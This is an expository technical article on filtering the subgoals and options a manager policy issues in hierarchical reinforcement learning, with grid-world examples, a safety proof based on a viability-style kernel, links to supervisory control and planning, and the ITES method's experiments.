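# Filtering the subgoals and options a manager may issue in hierarchical reinforcement learning

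## Managers, workers and filters on commands

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent's decisions between two levels. An upper policy, the manager, issues a command, which is either an intermediate target or a packaged behaviour. A lower policy, the worker, then takes the individual actions that carry out the command, often for many steps before the manager chooses again. A command filter removes, replaces or makes less likely some commands before they reach the worker, to keep the agent out of states that a safety rule forbids. Researchers have built such filters from sets of safe targets, calculations of where a system can go, rules in temporal logic (a formal language for statements about sequences of events) and estimates of the worker's reliability. All of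 these filters act when the manager chooses a command, but any harm happens later, while the worker is acting. The main question is therefore whether checking commands is enough when a worker may reach an approved target through unsafe states.

### Two levels of decision

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain environment. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, write it as a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \rho_0, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R(s, a, s')$ is the expected reward for that step, $\rho_0$ gives the probability of each starting state, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards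 count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. This sum doesn't mark any state as forbidden, so a designer who wants the agent to keep out of certain states has to add a penalty, a constraint or a filter.

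In a plain MDP the agent picks a new action at every step. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended the model with options, which are courses of action that last. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set $I$, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy $\pi$, which selects actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition $\beta$, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

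After every action the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The option ends there with probability $\beta(s_{t+1})$; otherwise its policy selects the next action. When the option ends, control returns to the manager. At this point, called the hand-back, the manager chooses among the options whose initiation sets contain the current state. The 1999 paper gives the example of an option for opening a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. The option can start only where there is a door, and it ends when the door is open. Another example is an option that docks a robot with its battery charger. It can start only while the charger is in sight, and it ends when the robot docks or loses sight of the charger.

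One option may run for three steps and the next for thirty, so the manager decides at irregular times while the worker acts at every step. The manager's problem is therefore a semi-Markov decision process, an MDP whose choices take varying amounts of time. This description assumes that the manager lets each option run to its end, which is known as call-and-return. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) points out that the description fails for systems that can interrupt an option before it ends.

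The words "manager" and "worker" come from feudal reinforcement learning, a design of the early 1990s in which the upper level sets subgoals and rewards the lower level for achieving them. A subgoal is a state or region that the worker is to reach. Such a worker is goal-conditioned: its policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ takes the subgoal $g$ as an input beside the state, so one network can pursue many targets. A standard version is HIRO, which Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested on simulated four-legged robots. Every $c$ steps the manager issues a subgoal in the form of a desired change in the robot's observations, and at each step the worker receives the reward

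$$r = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert_2,$$

which is minus the distance between the desired state and the state that the step produced. The arrangement has lasted. *S3* (2026) also has a manager that assigns a subgoal every $c$ steps and a worker whose reward depends on how close it gets.

This reward does not account for places the robot must avoid. Suppose a grid has cells A, B and C in its lower row, from left to right, and D, E and F directly above them. A robot starts at A and can stay put or move one cell up, down or sideways. It must keep out of B because people are working there. The manager sets C as the subgoal. On the direct route, A–B–C, the robot is at distance 1 from the subgoal after its first move and distance 0 after its second, for a total reward of −1. The detour A–D–E–F–C gives $-\sqrt{5} - \sqrt{2} - 1 - 0$, or about −4.65. A worker that maximises this reward will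 therefore go through B, and further training will make it do so more reliably.

Punishing the agent for entering B does not by itself fix this. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020) describe the usual set-up in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. The worker has no direct access to the environment's reward, which goes to the manager, summed over the interval between two subgoals. The manager may learn from the penalty to command C less often from A, but the worker still reaches C the same way. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) conclude in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that the established goal-conditioned methods have no safety guarantees, because they either assume that subgoals are safe or rely on carefully engineered rewards.

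### Safe sets, reachable sets and reach-avoid

The safe set contains the states that the safety rule permits, which for the robot are A, C, D, E and F. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) instead calls the permitted states the constraint set and the remaining ones the failure set. It reserves "safe set" for a set of permitted states from which some choice of controls can keep the system inside that same set. The distinction makes no difference for the robot, which can always stay where it is, but it matters for anything with momentum. Ascari and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light, which is harmless at that moment but may leave too little distance to stop once the light turns red. An action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, and *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats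 this as the basic problem of safety-critical control.

The reachable set contains every state that the system can enter within a given time, under stated assumptions about its actions and disturbances. Starting from A, the robot's reachable set is A, B and D after at most one move, and every cell except F after at most two. The set depends heavily on the assumptions. If the robot's program rules out any move into B, the two-move set shrinks to A, D and E. If the floor is also slippery, so that a robot trying to go up may slide right instead, the set includes B again.

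Control theorists often calculate backwards from the failure set to the states that lead to it. In the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) define the reachable set of a failure set as the states from which the system will fail despite the best available actions. The car that is too close to the red light is in such a state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* has a similar example with a delivery drone on a grid. A cell beside a building counts as dangerous, even though the drone has not hit anything, if a gust of wind could carry the drone into the wall whatever action it takes.

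A reach-avoid requirement combines a target with a prohibition: the system must reach the target without entering the forbidden set on the way. Ganai and colleagues give a payoff that captures this for a deterministic system. Let $l(s) \le 0$ exactly when $s$ is in the target set, and $g(s) > 0$ exactly when $s$ is in the failure set. For a policy that produces the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the payoff is

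$$\min_{t \le T} \; \max \Big\{ l(s_t),\; \max_{\tau \le t} g(s_\tau) \Big\},$$

and the policy succeeds if the result is zero or less. For the robot, take $l$ as the distance to C, and let $g$ be 1 in B and −1 elsewhere. The detour scores 0, a success. The direct route scores 1, because the inner maximum runs over all the states up to time $t$ and so keeps a record of the visit to B. If $g(s_t)$ stood in its place, so that only the state at time $t$ counted, the direct route would score 0 as well. The time limit matters too. With a hand-back after three moves the robot has no solution at all, although C is a permitted cell only two moves away.

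### Two meanings of "reachable"

In hierarchical learning, "reachable" usually describes the worker's competence. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) counts a subgoal as reachable if the worker finishes within a set distance of it. *DHP* (2025) simulates the worker for a fixed number of steps and compares its final state with the goal. Zhang and colleagues define a region of subgoals that the best possible policy could reach, on average, in at most $k$ steps, and steer the manager towards it because a smaller range of choices speeds up learning. Reachability is desirable in all of these cases, but in safety analysis it can be a danger, because a hazard is reachable if the system might enter it.

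A single command can satisfy one meaning and not the other. A worker that takes the direct route to C meets the criteria of *Strict Subgoal Execution* and *DHP*, which are both based on where the worker ends up. C is also within the two-step region of Zhang and colleagues, but only because the shortest path crosses B; without B, the distance would be four. A reachability check reported in a paper may therefore not test the safety of the subgoals at all.

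### The parts of a filter

Every command filter takes the proposed command as input, and nearly all take the current state as well. Many also need a model of the worker, which may be a bound on how far it strays from its course, a simulation of its policy or a record of its past successes. The filter uses these inputs to compute either a verdict, such as whether the subgoal lies in the safe set, or a number, such as the probability that the worker will finish without a violation. It then needs a way to handle commands that fail the check or score poorly.

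A filter can block the manager's command. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls a filter a pre-shield if it gives the learner a list of safe choices in advance, and a post-shield if it waits for the choice and replaces it when it is unsafe. A post-shield is easier to add to an existing system, but it can confuse learning because the reward that follows comes from the substitute. The article recommends crediting that reward to the choice that was carried out. If no choice is safe, the designer has to relax the requirement or fall back on a fixed response, such as braking or landing.

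A third possibility is to reweight. The filter of Ascari and colleagues multiplies the manager's probability for each option, $\Pi(o \mid s)$, by the estimated probability that the option will run safely, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\Pi^{+}(o \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, o)\,\Pi(o \mid s)}{\sum_{o'} P(\text{safe} \mid s, o')\,\Pi(o' \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the manager would pick one option with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and their chances of running safely are 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.30 and 0.36, so after rescaling the manager picks the riskier option about 45% of the time instead of 60%. The formula makes a risky option less likely but rules it out only if its estimated safety is zero. If all the options are equally risky, the formula changes nothing, however high the risk.

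Wang and colleagues describe filters on single actions in similar terms. A monitor checks the proposed action, a fallback policy can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme switches or blends between the two. Their guarantee of lasting safety requires that the system start in a state from which the fallback works and that the monitor accept the fallback's own actions. This is harder to achieve for commands, because the fallback must be something the worker can carry out, such as holding its position, and must stay safe until the next hand-back.

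### Reasons for filtering at the top

The first advantage of filtering a manager's commands is that there is less to check. Klissarov and colleagues note that a sequence of hundreds of primitive steps may reduce to a handful of decisions about options. The manager can also have few options to choose from. In the street-map experiments of Ascari and colleagues, it has four, one for each compass direction, and each runs to the next intersection. Subgoals are harder to filter. According to Zhang and colleagues, the space of possible subgoals is often as large as the state space, so a filter cannot test every candidate and has to work on whole regions or on the one subgoal that the manager proposes.

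A filter on commands can also cover a longer period than a filter on actions. The action-level shield that Ascari and colleagues started from evaluates only the next step or the next few. Extending it further would require a model of the environment's dynamics and much more computation for each evaluation. An option lasts until the next intersection, so a single estimate for the option covers that whole stretch.

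A designer can add a command filter without retraining the worker, since the filter only changes which commands the worker receives. In the method of Ascari and colleagues, the safety of an option depends on the worker's policy but not the manager's, so data gathered under one manager remain useful for another. Nachum and colleagues observed that while a worker is still learning, a command that produced one behaviour may later produce a different one, so a filter fitted to an early version of the worker can be inaccurate for a later one.

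The drawback is that the filter's judgement has to hold until the worker hands control back to the manager. Gorbov and colleagues encountered this problem with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where each step too close to a wall added to a safety cost. Training the manager to choose safe subgoals cut the cost substantially. Without matching safety training for the worker, however, the cost varied more from run to run, because the robot could still break the rule on its way to a safe subgoal. A filter might approve a command because the subgoal is safe, because a safe route to it exists, because this worker will probably take such a route, or because every run the worker could produce is safe. In the six-cell example, C is safe and so is the detour through D, E and F, but a worker trained only on distance still goes through B.

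## Four tests a command can pass, and when they keep the whole run safe

The four grounds for approving a command are claims about different things: a single state, the routes that exist, or the runs that a particular worker could produce. Let $X$ be the safe set. In state $s$ the manager issues a command $c$ with subgoal $g$, and the worker passes through states $s_0 = s, s_1, \dots, s_T$ until it hands back at time $T$. Let $\mathcal{P}(s,g)$ contain every route from $s$ to $g$ that the environment makes possible, and let $\mathcal{R}(s,c)$ contain every run that this worker could produce. The tests are then:

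- endpoint test: $g \in X$;
- safe-path test: $\exists \rho \in \mathcal{P}(s,g)\;\, \forall t:\; \rho_t \in X$;
- probability test: $\Pr\big[\, s_T = g \text{ and } \forall t \le T:\; s_t \in X \;\big|\; s, c \,\big] \ge p$, for a chosen threshold $p$;
- all-runs test: $\forall \rho \in \mathcal{R}(s,c)\;\, \forall t:\; \rho_t \in X$.

The endpoint and safe-path tests don't depend on the worker, so replacing a careful worker with a reckless one doesn't change either result. A command that passes the probability test at any threshold above zero also passes the safe-path test, because the worker sometimes takes a safe route, and it therefore passes the endpoint test too. But a command can pass the all-runs test without passing either of these. For example, if the worker never moves, a command passes the all-runs test even if its subgoal is in the middle of a fire.

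### A grid with an unsafe centre

Suppose the cells of a 3×3 grid are numbered like a telephone keypad, from 1, 2, 3 along the top to 7, 8, 9 along the bottom. The centre, cell 5, is unsafe. A robot with the same moves as in the six-cell example stands at 4, and the manager commands it to go to 6. The command passes the endpoint test because cell 6 is safe, and it passes the safe-path test because the four-move detour 4–1–2–3–6 avoids the centre. But a worker that takes the shortest path goes 4–5–6, through the unsafe cell.

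A second worker detours nine times in ten and cuts through the centre the rest of the time. It passes a probability test set at 0.85 and fails the all-runs test. Two further workers, one that always detours and one that never leaves cell 4, complete the comparison:

| Worker, commanded from 4 to 6 | Endpoint | Safe-path | Probability (0.85) | All-runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path | pass | pass | fail | fail |
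| Detours nine times in ten | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Always detours | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Never moves | pass | pass | fail | pass |

A threshold of 0.85 applies to one command, and the risk grows as the manager issues more of them. If the nine-in-ten worker shuttles between 4 and 6 ten times, choosing its route independently each time, the chance that it avoids the centre every time is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. For a worker that only just met the threshold, the chance would be about 20%. To keep the probability of a safe ten-command run at 0.85, the filter would have to require about 0.984 for each command.

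The manager can still use the shortest-path worker safely if it chooses its subgoals well. Commands to go to 1, then 3, then 6 each have a single shortest path, and none of these paths crosses the centre. A command to go from 4 to 2 has two equally short routes, 4–1–2 and 4–5–2, so the all-runs test must reject it unless the filter has information about how the worker breaks ties. Closer subgoals give the worker fewer chances to go wrong, but the manager has to make three decisions instead of one.

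### When filtering commands is enough

Even the all-runs test looks no further than the next hand-back. A filter that has to protect the whole run needs to know that the manager will have another safe command to issue when the worker stops. For any set of states $Z$ inside $X$, define the acceptable commands in $s$ as

$$A(s,Z) = \{\, c : \text{every } \rho \in \mathcal{R}(s,c) \text{ stays in } X \text{ and, if it ends, ends in } Z \,\}.$$

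Let $K$ be the largest $Z \subseteq X$ for which $A(s,Z)$ is non-empty at every $s$ in $Z$. This set always exists, although it may be empty. If two sets have the property, so does their union, since a command that always hands back inside one of them also hands back inside the union.

When there are finitely many states and commands, a simple procedure finds $K$. It starts with all of $X$ and deletes every state from which no command both keeps the worker safe and ends inside the current set. Each deletion leaves fewer states where a command may end, so the procedure rechecks the remaining states until a full pass deletes nothing.

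Suppose now that the system starts in $K$ and that the filter lets through only commands in $A(s,K)$. Suppose also that each command lasts at least one step. Then every state of the whole run is safe. The proof is by induction on the number of commands issued:

1. Before the first command the system is in $K$, which lies inside $X$, so the only state visited so far is safe.
2. Assume that the system is in $K$ after $n$ commands and that every state so far has been safe. By the definition of $K$, at least one acceptable command exists, and the filter permits only acceptable ones. Whichever of them the manager issues, the worker stays in $X$ until it hands back.
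3. If the worker hands back, it does so inside $K$, and the assumption holds again after $n+1$ commands. If it never hands back, it stays in $X$ forever.

Every moment of the run falls within some command, so no unsafe state can occur. The proof also shows that inside $K$ the filter always has a command it can approve, so it needs no fallback there.

Control theory has a close counterpart. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) defines the viability kernel as the set of states from which some controller can preserve safety, and calls it the discriminating kernel when disturbances also act on the system. Such a kernel can be used in model predictive control, where a controller plans over a short window, carries out part of the plan and then plans again. If every plan must end inside the kernel, the next planning problem always has a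 solution. Requiring the worker to hand back control inside $K$ likewise ensures that the manager has a safe command to issue next.

### What goes wrong without each assumption

The proof assumes that the worker behaves as the filter's model predicts. Suppose the model describes a worker that always detours, but the real worker cuts through the centre one time in ten. The filter approves the command from 4 to 6 because its model omits those runs, and on average one trip in ten enters cell 5. Further training can cause this mismatch, and so can a floor that is more slippery than the model allows. The proof still holds if $\mathcal{R}(s,c)$ contains every real run along with some that never happen, though the extra runs may make the filter reject good commands.

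A second assumption is that the filter examines every state between the command and the hand-back. A filter that checks the robot's position only on every second move checks the shortest-path worker at 4 and 6 but not at 5, so it detects no violation. Engineers meet this problem when a digital controller measures a continuous system at intervals and holds the system's input constant between measurements. According to *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014), a design that treats time as a series of samples ignores what the real system does between them, which can be crucial when the constraint concerns safety. The paper adds that guarantees computed for a controller that can vary the input at any time do not carry over to one that must hold it constant between samples.

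A manager is in the same position as the controller that holds its input. If "go to 6" is the only command available at 4 and the worker takes the shortest path, cell 4 is outside $K$, even though a controller that picked every move could keep the robot there indefinitely. A safe set computed for individual actions is therefore not necessarily safe for commands.

The remaining assumption is that the worker returns control inside $K$. Suppose a conveyor belt carries anything on cell 7 to cell 8 and anything on cell 8 into the centre, and the manager chooses again after every move. The command "go to 7" from cell 4 passes the all-runs test because both cells are safe. At 7, every command passes because the belt takes the robot to 8, which is also safe. At 8, every command ends in the centre. The procedure for finding $K$ deletes cell 8 on its first pass and cell 7 on its second, which leaves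 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. A filter based on $K$ would therefore have blocked the command to go to 7.

Interrupting a command can break this last assumption even when the worker behaves perfectly. An option for crossing a narrow bridge may be able to start only on the bank. Halfway across, the robot is safe as long as the option continues, but the manager may have no safe option that can start there. The proof allows the worker to pass through such states because the manager makes no decision in them. If the manager can stop an option early, every state where it might do so must be in $K$.

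### Who chooses the route

The safe-path test is a sound basis for approval when whoever relies on the test also chooses the route. This is usual in planning, where a program first chooses high-level actions and then fills in the details. *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) uses angelic semantics, in which a high-level action stands for a set of detailed plans and the planner may pick the best one. One of the paper's actions contains every path that stays in region 2 and ends in region 3.

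The planner uses a lower and an upper bound on the cost of the best of these paths, so it does not have to list them. An infinite lower bound means no path exists, and a finite upper bound means at least one exists from every starting state the bound covers. If the action permits only safe paths, a finite upper bound proves that the command passes the safe-path test. To chain two such guarantees, Vega-Brown and Roy require the set of states in which the first action may end to lie wholly within the set from which the second guarantee holds. An overlap between the sets is not enough, just as it is not enough for a worker to hand back control inside $K$ most of the time.

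In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the worker's trained policy chooses the route, not the manager. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2023), in *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories*, separate "angelic" choices, which the agent controls, from "devilish" ones, which it does not. In their example, a car must get from location 11 to location 13 and may have a flat tyre on any stretch of road. The direct route through location 12 takes two drives, but 12 has no spare tyre, so a puncture there strands the car. A longer route takes four drives, and every location along it has a spare. The direct route is a weak plan, which succeeds if the environment's choices are favourable, and the longer route is a strong plan, which succeeds whatever those choices are.

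The manager does not control the worker's choice of route, just as it does not control punctures, even though the worker is part of the same agent. The choice would be angelic only if the worker took a safe route whenever one existed. The safe-path test is sufficient for such a worker, provided that the environment cannot push it off the route. Training the worker for safety, as Gorbov and colleagues did, can move it towards this property.

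Jensen and Veloso (2011), in *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains*, show how the two standards lead to different calculations. Let $\delta(s,a)$ be the set of states to which action $a$ may lead from $s$. The weak preimage of a set $V$ contains the states where some action has at least one outcome in $V$, and the strong preimage contains those where some action has all its outcomes there:

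$$\exists a:\; \delta(s,a) \cap V \neq \emptyset \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists a:\; \delta(s,a) \subseteq V.$$

A strong planner works backwards from the goal using strong preimages, while Jensen and Veloso's "optimistic" planner accepts weak ones. The procedure for finding $K$ works like the strong planner, but it uses commands instead of actions and also requires every state along the way to be safe.

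Jensen and Veloso defend optimistic planning with the example of a robot that is lifting a block while a baby may hit the robot and disable it. No plan can guarantee success, so they argue that the robot should keep lifting for as long as it works, since the alternative is no plan at all. This argument is good when the worst outcome is an unfinished task, but weaker when it is entering a forbidden state, because the manager can often tell the worker to stay where it is instead of issuing a risky command.

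The stronger guarantee is also harder to check. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* (Eiter, Faber and colleagues, 2001) defines a secure plan as one that can start from any permitted initial state and reaches the goal however the state evolves. With the number of steps fixed, deciding whether an optimistic plan exists is NP-complete, while deciding whether a secure plan exists is $\Sigma_3^P$-complete, two levels higher in a hierarchy where each level adds another alternation between "there exists" and "for all". With no limit on length, the problems are PSPACE-complete and NEXPTIME-complete respectively. Checking one proposed command, as a filter does, is easier than finding a plan, but the check must still cover every run instead of finding one that works. Some planners work like a filter. *Answer Set Planning*, a survey by Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2022), describes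 a loop that generates an optimistic plan, tests whether it is secure and, if it is not, tries the next.

### When high-level steps can be trusted

A manager reasons with a simplified model of the world, and its conclusions may fail in the detailed one. In *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024) define when a high-level description is a sound abstraction of a low-level one. Whenever the high-level description implies that a sequence of actions is possible and achieves some condition, the low-level description must imply that the sequence has a workable refinement after which the condition holds. Their definition matches high-level situations with low-level ones so that the match persists after every step. The agent can therefore refine each step independently, because however it carries out one step, the next one in the sequence is still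 possible.

Their example is a delivery from a warehouse to a café. One route, B, passes through a location called L3. The low-level rules close the road to L3 to express shipments and, in bad weather, to all shipments. The high-level description omits L3 and the weather and only bars priority shipments from route B, and the translation defines "priority" as "express, or in bad weather". The restriction on L3 thus becomes a condition for choosing route B, which a command filter can apply.

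Soundness still guarantees only that a suitable refinement exists. The delivery never breaks the rule about L3 because the low-level description makes the forbidden road impossible to take, so every executable refinement obeys the rule. A learned worker's policy, by contrast, can output any action unless a designer restricts it. In the grid, "go to 6" has a safe refinement from every safe cell, but the shortest-path worker at 4 chooses an unsafe one.

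### What the upper level can see

Supervisory control theory deals with a similar problem in systems that move from event to event, such as machines in a factory. A supervisor can disable controllable events, such as starting a machine, but cannot prevent uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown. In 1990 Zhong and Wonham worked out when a supervisor that receives only a summary of these events can rely on the lower level to carry out its decisions. *Hierarchical Robust Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Zamani Fekri and Hashtrudi-Zad, 2008) restates the construction. The upper level receives an event when the system reaches a "vocal" low-level state, and the states between vocal ones are silent. The upper level forbids certain reported events, and the lower level enforces this by disabling controllable events that would lead to them.

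The arrangement has hierarchical consistency if

$$\theta\big(L(\gamma_{lo}/G_{lo})\big) = E_{hi},$$

where $L(\gamma_{lo}/G_{lo})$ is the set of event sequences that remain possible at the lower level under control, $\theta$ translates each sequence into the events reported upwards, and $E_{hi}$ is the set of reports that the upper-level supervisor intends to allow. The reports that can occur are then exactly the intended ones.

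Zhong and Wonham gave two conditions that together guarantee this. The first, output control consistency, requires that the silent paths leading to a vocal state either all contain a controllable event or all lack one. Otherwise, it would be unclear whether the upper level could forbid the event reported there. The second rules out "partners", which are two controllable reports that share a controllable event, after which at least one of them can follow through uncontrollable events alone. Preventing that report means disabling the shared event, which also prevents the other.

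Both ideas apply to the grid. If the only report is "arrived at 6", the supervisor cannot distinguish the route through the centre from the detour, so hierarchical consistency can hold even while the robot drives through cell 5. Making cell 5 vocal fixes this, because entering it then produces a report that the supervisor can forbid. With the nine-in-ten worker, however, "entered 5" and "arrived at 6" become partners. The supervisor can control whether the trip starts but not which route the worker takes, so it can prevent the unsafe trips only by forbidding the safe ones too. The all-runs test leads to the same conclusion.

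Choosing what to report is harder when the supervisor cannot observe every low-level event. In *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, Komenda and Masopust (2022) study conditions under which the two levels still agree, and prove that checking these conditions is PSPACE-hard even for finite automata. They recommend building the summary to meet a stricter condition that is easy to verify, for example by including every observable event. This makes the upper level's model larger.

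### Staying safe and finishing the task

The induction proof guarantees that the robot stays safe, but not that it reaches cell 6. A manager could command it to stay at 4 forever, or send it back and forth between 4 and 1, and every state would be safe. Guaranteeing arrival requires a second calculation inside $K$. It starts with a list of the goal states, then adds every state from which some acceptable command is sure to end in a state already on the list, and repeats until nothing changes. If the robot starts in a listed state and the manager always issues the command that got the current state added, the robot reaches the goal after a finite number of commands.

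This is a strong plan made of commands, which may be too strict a requirement. If a gripper sometimes drops an object, no fixed number of attempts can guarantee success. Planners then often settle for a strong cyclic plan, under which the agent may fail and retry but can always still reach the goal. *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (2022) notes that such a plan may revisit the same states without limit, and that it reaches the goal with probability one only under a fairness assumption, which is roughly that an outcome that remains possible on endless attempts will eventually occur. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) describes a strong plan as a winning strategy against an adversary and a strong cyclic plan as a winning strategy against nature.

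*The Planning Spectrum* (Pistore and Vardi, 2011) describes these grades as a game over the outcomes of actions. A weak plan succeeds if a friendly player picks every outcome, and a strong plan succeeds even if a hostile player does. A strong cyclic plan succeeds if the hostile player picks outcomes for a finite time and the friendly player then takes over. The paper shows that these are the only three grades when the goal is to reach a state, however often the players alternate.

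Letting the friendly player take over later does not help with the goal of never entering cell 5. If the hostile player can steer the robot into the centre during its turn, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A strong cyclic guarantee of safety is therefore the same as a strong one. Fairness even works against the manager here. If the manager repeatedly commands the nine-in-ten worker to cross, the assumption that the worker will eventually take the detour also implies that it will eventually go through the centre.

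Supervisory control also treats safety and completion as separate requirements. Schmidt, Moor and Perk (2008), in *Nonblocking Hierarchical Control*, note that the original work on hierarchical consistency left out marking, which identifies completed tasks. Wong and Wonham later introduced "observers", summaries which ensure that the lower level, whatever it has done so far, can still complete any task the upper level considers open. Seow (2013), in *Organizational Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, builds hierarchies of several levels on a version of consistency that includes marking. The resulting systems are nonblocking, meaning every partial run can be extended to a completed one. A nonblocking supervisor would not send the robot to a cell from which it could never reach 6, but it might let the robot circle between 1 and 4 indefinitely.

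## Restricting subgoals to a set judged safe

The simplest command filter applies the endpoint test, which checks only whether the subgoal is safe. In a small grid, the designer can list the safe cells. But a walking robot moves through a continuous space, often without a map of the hazards, so a filter may have to learn from experience which subgoals are safe. Gorbov and colleagues built such a filter into their method, ITES (Imagine To Ensure Safety), but they had to add several other parts before the robot could reach those subgoals safely.

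### How ITES scores a subgoal

ITES works in a constrained MDP, which adds a cost and a cost limit $d$ to the usual model. Each step in a hazardous state has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. The agent must maximise its reward while keeping the expected total cost of an episode at or below $d$. The manager issues a subgoal every $k$ steps, where $k$ is 20 in the harder tasks and 10 in the easier ones.

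The starting point is HRAC, the method that Zhang and colleagues designed to keep subgoals within $k$ steps of the agent. HRAC learns which states are close from recorded runs: two states count as adjacent if the agent has travelled from one to the other in at most $k$ steps. An adjacency network $\psi$ then turns each state into a point, so that the distance between two points shows whether the states are adjacent. Its training minimises the average over pairs of states of

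$$l\,\max\big(\lVert\psi(s_i)-\psi(s_j)\rVert-\epsilon,\,0\big) + (1-l)\,\max\big(\epsilon+\delta-\lVert\psi(s_i)-\psi(s_j)\rVert,\,0\big),$$

where $l$ is 1 for an adjacent pair and 0 for any other. With the ITES settings, $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.2$, the first term pulls adjacent states to within a distance of 1 and the second pushes other states at least 1.2 apart. The manager then incurs a penalty, $L_{adj}$, for a subgoal that the network places too far away. The adjacency labels record how long a trip took but not what the agent passed through. If the worker once walked straight across a danger zone, the states on either side can count as adjacent.

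ITES estimates safety with a second network, the cost model $C_M(g,s)$, which gives the probability that subgoal $g$ is safe, given what the agent observes in state $s$. The network is trained on a balanced sample of visited states labelled safe or hazardous. Using a probability instead of a yes-or-no output encourages the manager to choose subgoals well inside the safe region, since the estimate falls near the boundary. In one maze, the model identified only 20–30% of the hazardous states after a warm start of 30,000 random steps, and it took about 500,000 training steps to perform well.

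The manager learns by minimising a loss that combines these parts. If $g^*$ is the final goal of the task, the loss is

$$L^h = -Q^h(s,g,g^*) + \beta_{adj}\,L_{adj}(s,g) - \beta_{safe}\,C_M(g,s) + \lambda\,Q_c^h(s,g,g^*).$$

The first term favours subgoals that lead to high reward, the second keeps them close and the third favours those that look safe. The weight $\beta_{safe}$ is 800 in the harder tasks. If one subgoal has a 90% chance of being safe and another has a 60% chance, the safety term favours the safer one by $800 \times 0.3 = 240$. The manager will still learn to prefer the riskier subgoal if its expected reward, on the scale used in training, is more than 240 higher and the other terms are equal.

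Gorbov and colleagues first tried the loss without its last term and found it insufficient, because the manager could learn to place subgoals in safe regions that the worker could not easily reach, such as behind an obstacle. The worker then had to find a long way round. They therefore added a term based on a cost critic, $Q_c^h$, which estimates the discounted cost over the rest of the episode if the manager issues $g$. The critic learns from the costs that the worker incurs during each $k$-step interval. This is the only safety term in the manager's loss that depends on the worker's route, so its estimate for the same subgoal can be higher when the worker takes less safe routes.

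The factor $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, sets how much this cost matters. Training adjusts it by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + Q_c^h(s,g,g^*) - d\big),$$

which raises the price of cost while the estimate exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. If the limit is 25 and the critic predicts 30, $\lambda$ rises by 5.

All of this happens during training. When ITES runs, the manager samples a subgoal from its policy every $k$ steps and the worker starts towards it, with no check in between. ITES therefore makes unsafe commands less likely but cannot block them. A designer could reject every subgoal that $C_M$ scores below some threshold, but this would still test only the endpoint and would be subject to the model's errors.

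### Imagined steps for the worker

A robot can still act unsafely on the way to a safe subgoal, for example by accelerating too hard. ITES therefore also trains the worker for safety, using a world model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The world model averages the predictions of several neural networks. During training, the worker's policy acts inside this model for $n$ imagined steps, where $n$ is a random number from 1 to $k-1$. The cost model then scores the last imagined state, and a higher score lowers the worker's loss.

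Scoring one random step gives an unbiased estimate of the average safety of the imagined route. Gorbov and colleagues also tried adding up the costs of all the imagined steps, but training became less stable and the results were less safe. They attribute this to exploding gradients and to prediction errors that build up over 10 to 20 steps.

An average can hide a short violation. With $k=20$, a route has 19 imagined states that the method might score. If 18 are certainly safe and the other is certainly in a danger zone, the average is $18/19$, or about 0.95. The all-runs test would reject this route because of that one state.

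### What the experiments measured

The harder experiments use two simulated tasks. In SafeAntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a C-shaped or W-shaped maze, and each step within a set distance of a wall adds 1 to the cost. The robot senses its position and the state of its joints but not the obstacles. In SafePusher, a robot arm with seven joints pushes an object to a target, and each step the object spends in a hazardous area adds 1 to the cost. Gorbov and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and evaluated it over 40 episodes. The table compares ITES with the single-level method that succeeded most often at each task.

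| Task | Maximum steps | Cost limit | ITES success | ITES cost | Best single-level success | Cost of that method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 500 | 25 | 88% | 15.2 ± 17.3 | 38% | 83.6 |
| W-shaped maze | 500 | 200 | 35% | 183 ± 16.5 | 5% | 154 |
| SafePusher | 100 | 25 | 42% | 12.8 ± 0.87 | 5% | 54.7 |

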